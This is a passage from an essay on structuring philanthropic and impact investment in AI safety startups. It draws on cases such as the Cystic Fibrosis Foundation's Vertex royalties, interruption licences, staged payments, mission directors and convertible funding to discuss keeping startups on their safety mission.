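The remedy also depends on who owns the rest of the company. If the donor has a small stake and venture investors own most of the company, those investors can press the founders to choose the commercial plan. Coefficient Giving's practice of donating its shares to a malaria charity keeps a financial interest out of its policy work, but a charity that wants to buy as many bed nets as possible has a reason to prefer the more profitable plan. The donation would therefore weaken the remedy unless Coefficient keeps some say over the shares.

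The payment in the last row is a *pay-for-success* contract. In 2014, Massachusetts raised $12 million from Goldman Sachs and other investors for life-skills and job training for young men at risk of reoffending. The state agreed to pay up to $16 million if fewer of them were convicted again. Chowdhry and colleagues also propose the reverse, a "social impact guarantee", which pays the social investor more if the project *fails* to reach its social goal. Both contracts require a result that outsiders can observe. Courts record convictions, but a startup could earn a bonus for a higher safety score just by switching to a newer model.

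Roth (2020) argues in *Impact Investing* that an investor can curb wasteful spending, for instance by claiming some of the revenue that a grantee could keep and waste. Investment may also let an organization pursue new ways to make a profit and grow larger than it would on grants. Roth applies the theory to Husk Power, an Indian company that makes electricity from rice husks and sells it to poor villagers. For Husk, a new customer usually means another household with electricity. A safety startup's new customers may want something that does little for safety, so the growth Roth describes could help or harm a safety donor's purpose.

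A donor can also own shares in a good company without changing what it does. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* applies the test of additionality, under which an investment has impact only if it produces benefits that would not have occurred without it. By that test, a donor who buys shares in a startup with plenty of willing investors adds nothing, however much safety work the startup does.

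Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, examine what happens when investors with social aims compete to own the same valuable companies. They find that some strategies do more good and earn more than the usual ones, partly because bidding for popular companies is expensive. They also conclude that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. A profitable company needs less help, which leaves social investors with more money for others. For a safety startup, this conclusion holds only if the extra profit doesn't come from work that makes AI more dangerous.

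A fund with social aims can get companies to do less harm, even when ordinary investors will finance any profitable project. But according to Oehmke and Opp's *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2024), the fund's rules must allow it to accept lower returns in order to reduce harm, and it must judge the benefit against what would happen if it didn't invest. A safety fund that has promised its backers the highest available return can't accept a lower one.

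### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation is the best-known charity to have funded companies in return for a share of the proceeds. Scientists found the gene for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs, in 1989. In 1998, median predicted survival was still only 32 years, and no breakthrough drugs were in development. The foundation's president phoned drug companies to offer money, but only two called back, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

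In 2000 the foundation committed $40 million to Aurora Biosciences, whose robots could test thousands of compounds a day. Vertex Pharmaceuticals later took over Aurora and continued the work, and the foundation's support for it eventually reached $150 million. The foundation also had some control over the research. Under a 2004 agreement, Vertex needed the foundation's consent to choose which of two approaches would get most of the programme's resources.

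American regulators approved the first resulting drug, Kalydeco, in 2012. Trikafta, which treats the underlying cause of the disease in many more patients, followed in 2019.

The foundation was entitled to royalties on sales. Xconomy's *CF Foundation Cashes Out on Kalydeco in $3.3B Sale to Royalty Pharma* gives the rates as "single-digit to sub-teen". In 2014 the foundation sold most of these rights to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion. It sold the rest in 2020 for $575 million, plus a possible further $75 million. Mintz, the law firm that advised it on the second sale, puts the total at about $4 billion.

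That is about 27 times what the foundation had given Vertex. But the foundation had also backed other companies, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* puts the foundation's total investment in drug companies at $450 million. Measured against that total, the return was about nine to one, still enough to pay for a lot of further research.

Few other charities have had comparable success. Matthew McCoy and three colleagues looked at 130 patient groups in a network that promotes this kind of funding, and only 12 percent reported investing in companies. McCoy told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that he had seen no other success on this scale. Nobody knows how many such investments have failed, because charities publicize the ones that work.

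Besides giving money, the foundation had built a network of clinics and a patient registry, which made trials possible. Campbell (2018), writing for the foundation in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress*, credits the success partly to laboratory tests that used lung cells from patients and to the sharing of scientific tools. A safety funder could similarly give startups access to computing power, realistic test data or developers' systems.

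Critics objected mainly to the price. *Ivacaftor Therapy in CF Patients* puts the cost of Kalydeco (ivacaftor) at about $300,000 per patient a year, for life. Vertex gave the drug free to many uninsured patients, but private and public insurers paid most of the cost, according to WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*. Taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums therefore bore much of it.

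Paul Quinton, a cystic fibrosis researcher who has the disease, wanted the foundation to do more to bring the price down and worried about the appearance of a conflict of interest (quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Is the CF Foundation's $3.3B royalty windfall good or bad for patients?*). In *Stop Subsidizing Big Pharma*, Hinkes-Jones objected to the whole approach as a way of privatizing science.

The foundation could have asked for something other than money. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* contrasts the foundation's royalty deal with the licences negotiated by two nonprofits, the Medicines for Malaria Venture and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which have several times got drug companies to agree to affordable prices. A safety donor could likewise accept a lower financial return if the startup lets regulators and academics use its tests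 for free.

The foundation's money probably changed what companies worked on, since hardly any were interested beforehand. The effect of its later payments is less clear. After the 2014 sale, the foundation agreed to give Vertex another $75 million and $6 million a year for research, according to Endpoints News' *Vertex snares $75M windfall in revised CFF deal*. By then Vertex had an approved drug and good commercial reasons to continue.

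The comparison with AI safety is weakest on measurement. Vertex could sell its drugs only after trials showed they helped patients, so the foundation earned royalties from the result it wanted. No regulator tests whether a monitor would stop a scheming AI system, so a royalty on the monitor's sales would pay the startup's donor whether or not the monitor worked.

### Payments in stages and dormant rights

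Medical charities often release money in stages, as a project reaches agreed milestones. The Foundation Fighting Blindness moved towards this method as its field progressed from basic science to treatments, according to *Progress in Inherited Retinal Disease Drug Discovery and Development*. More than 30 treatments for inherited retinal diseases are now in clinical development, compared with a few a decade earlier. But the foundation currently funds only one of them, and scientific knowledge has also improved, so this growth is weak evidence about the effect of milestones.

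Paying in stages limits what a donor loses when a startup changes course. Suppose a donor promises $1 million each to ten startups, and three change course within six months. If the donor pays everything at the start, those three receive $3 million. If it pays each startup $250,000 first and the rest after six months, they receive $750,000, which saves the donor $2.25 million, provided it notices the change. But staging gives no protection against a company that changes course after the final payment, and founders may concentrate on whatever the milestones measure. A donor also loses its influence over a firm that no longer wants its money. In the Energy Department's programme, many of the most promising firms never applied for the larger second grant.

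Charities also have a protection that applies after the money is spent. Schaner & Lubitz's *The Importance of An Interruption License* (2009) describes a clause that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's lawyers have put into many of about 100 deals between charities and companies. The charity receives an exclusive licence to whatever the company invents with its money, but can use it only if the company stops making reasonable efforts to develop a product. The lawyers thought a charity couldn't realistically dictate a company's priorities, but hoped that the threat of losing the rights would persuade a company to resume work.

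Altus Pharmaceuticals gave up such rights when it couldn't afford the final trial of its treatment for digestive problems caused by cystic fibrosis. The foundation had already put about $25 million into the treatment. *Disease Charities Bargain for New Drug Profits* (Ledford, 2011) reports that the foundation took over the rights and found a new developer, and that the drug ended up with Eli Lilly. The foundation sold its royalty rights and spent the money on other research. The licence had kept the project alive, but it had not yet produced a medicine because regulators still wanted more trials.

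In a similar case from 2008, the lawyers' client also offered the original company a share of any royalties, although it didn't have to. The client needed the help of the company's staff, many of whom were about to lose their jobs.

These cases are good evidence that a licence can let others continue work that a company has abandoned. They are weaker evidence that a licence keeps a company to its mission, because both companies stopped for lack of money. A licence might also be less useful in AI, where a startup's code can be out of date within a year and much of its knowledge leaves with its staff. A licence would be more useful for a private set of tests that another organization could maintain.

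### Safeguards for safety startups

A donor could adapt this idea by requiring a startup to repay the money if it changes course. Medical funders already collect repayments when a product succeeds. *Funding Translational Research* (2017) describes a $19.8 million award to Aeglea BioTherapeutics from CPRIT, a public cancer research fund in Texas. Aeglea would owe 3 percent of its first $500 million in revenue, rising to 5 percent of revenue above $1 billion, until it had repaid four times the award. That would take about $1.9 billion in revenue. If the drug failed, Aeglea would owe little or nothing.

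A safety startup could instead owe a royalty only on products outside its agreed purpose. If a testing company took a $1 million grant and later earned $20 million a year from selling training environments, a 5 percent royalty would return the grant in one year, and the donor could then support someone else. The royalty probably wouldn't stop the company from entering such a profitable business. It would also give the company a reason to call its new products safety tools, so the contract would need an independent person to decide which products fall outside the agreed purpose. Repayment on success is common, but this version is untested.

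*Publication duties* are simpler to enforce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires open licences by default, so others can keep using the results even if the company abandons the research. Evidence on publicly funded patents shows that such knowledge spreads widely, but it doesn't show that a duty to publish keeps a firm working on safety. Publishing can also spread capabilities, so a donor might require a company to publish its findings about dangerous behaviour but let it withhold training methods.

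*PBC status* gives directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. A donor without shares generally has no right to enforce the company's public purpose. Chowdhry and colleagues see such legal forms as protecting managers from pressure for profit, and think well-designed shares or contracts could add to that protection. The status is also a weak sign of commitment because early investors are indifferent to it.

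*Mission directors* can act when nobody outside the company knows that its plans are changing. Apollo's first mission director has served for less than a year and Luthien's seat is empty, so neither company has yet tested the idea in a serious dispute. OpenAI's board had far more power and still lost to its staff in 2023. A more limited power might be easier to use. For example, a donor could ask that a company get its mission director's consent before selling itself or closing its safety research team, while leaving ordinary business decisions to the rest of the board.

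Marius Hobbhahn has proposed *convertible funding* for researchers who don't yet know whether their work could become a business. A philanthropist or investor would pay for six months of exploration. If the team found a product that improves safety and can make money, it would form a public benefit corporation and the payment would become equity. If not, it would form a nonprofit and the payment would become a donation. Hobbhahn names four programmes that come close to this, including Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, but the full arrangement remains untested.

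Its main attraction is that founders wouldn't have to choose a legal form to get their first money, as Luthien had to when it joined Seldon. The funder would also share in any commercial gains from the research. Suppose the funder gives $200,000 each to ten teams, and four become companies in which its stakes are valued at $200,000 each. It would then hold $800,000 of shares and have donated $1.2 million to nonprofits.

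The result could depend on who decides after six months. A commercial funder gets nothing back from a nonprofit, so it will be tempted to judge that every project could be a business. A philanthropic funder has less reason to do so, and could reduce the temptation further by letting an independent panel decide or by promising each nonprofit a follow-on grant. Six months is also early to decide. Goodfire and Patronus increased their work on training long after their first six months, when a convertible payment would already have become ordinary equity.
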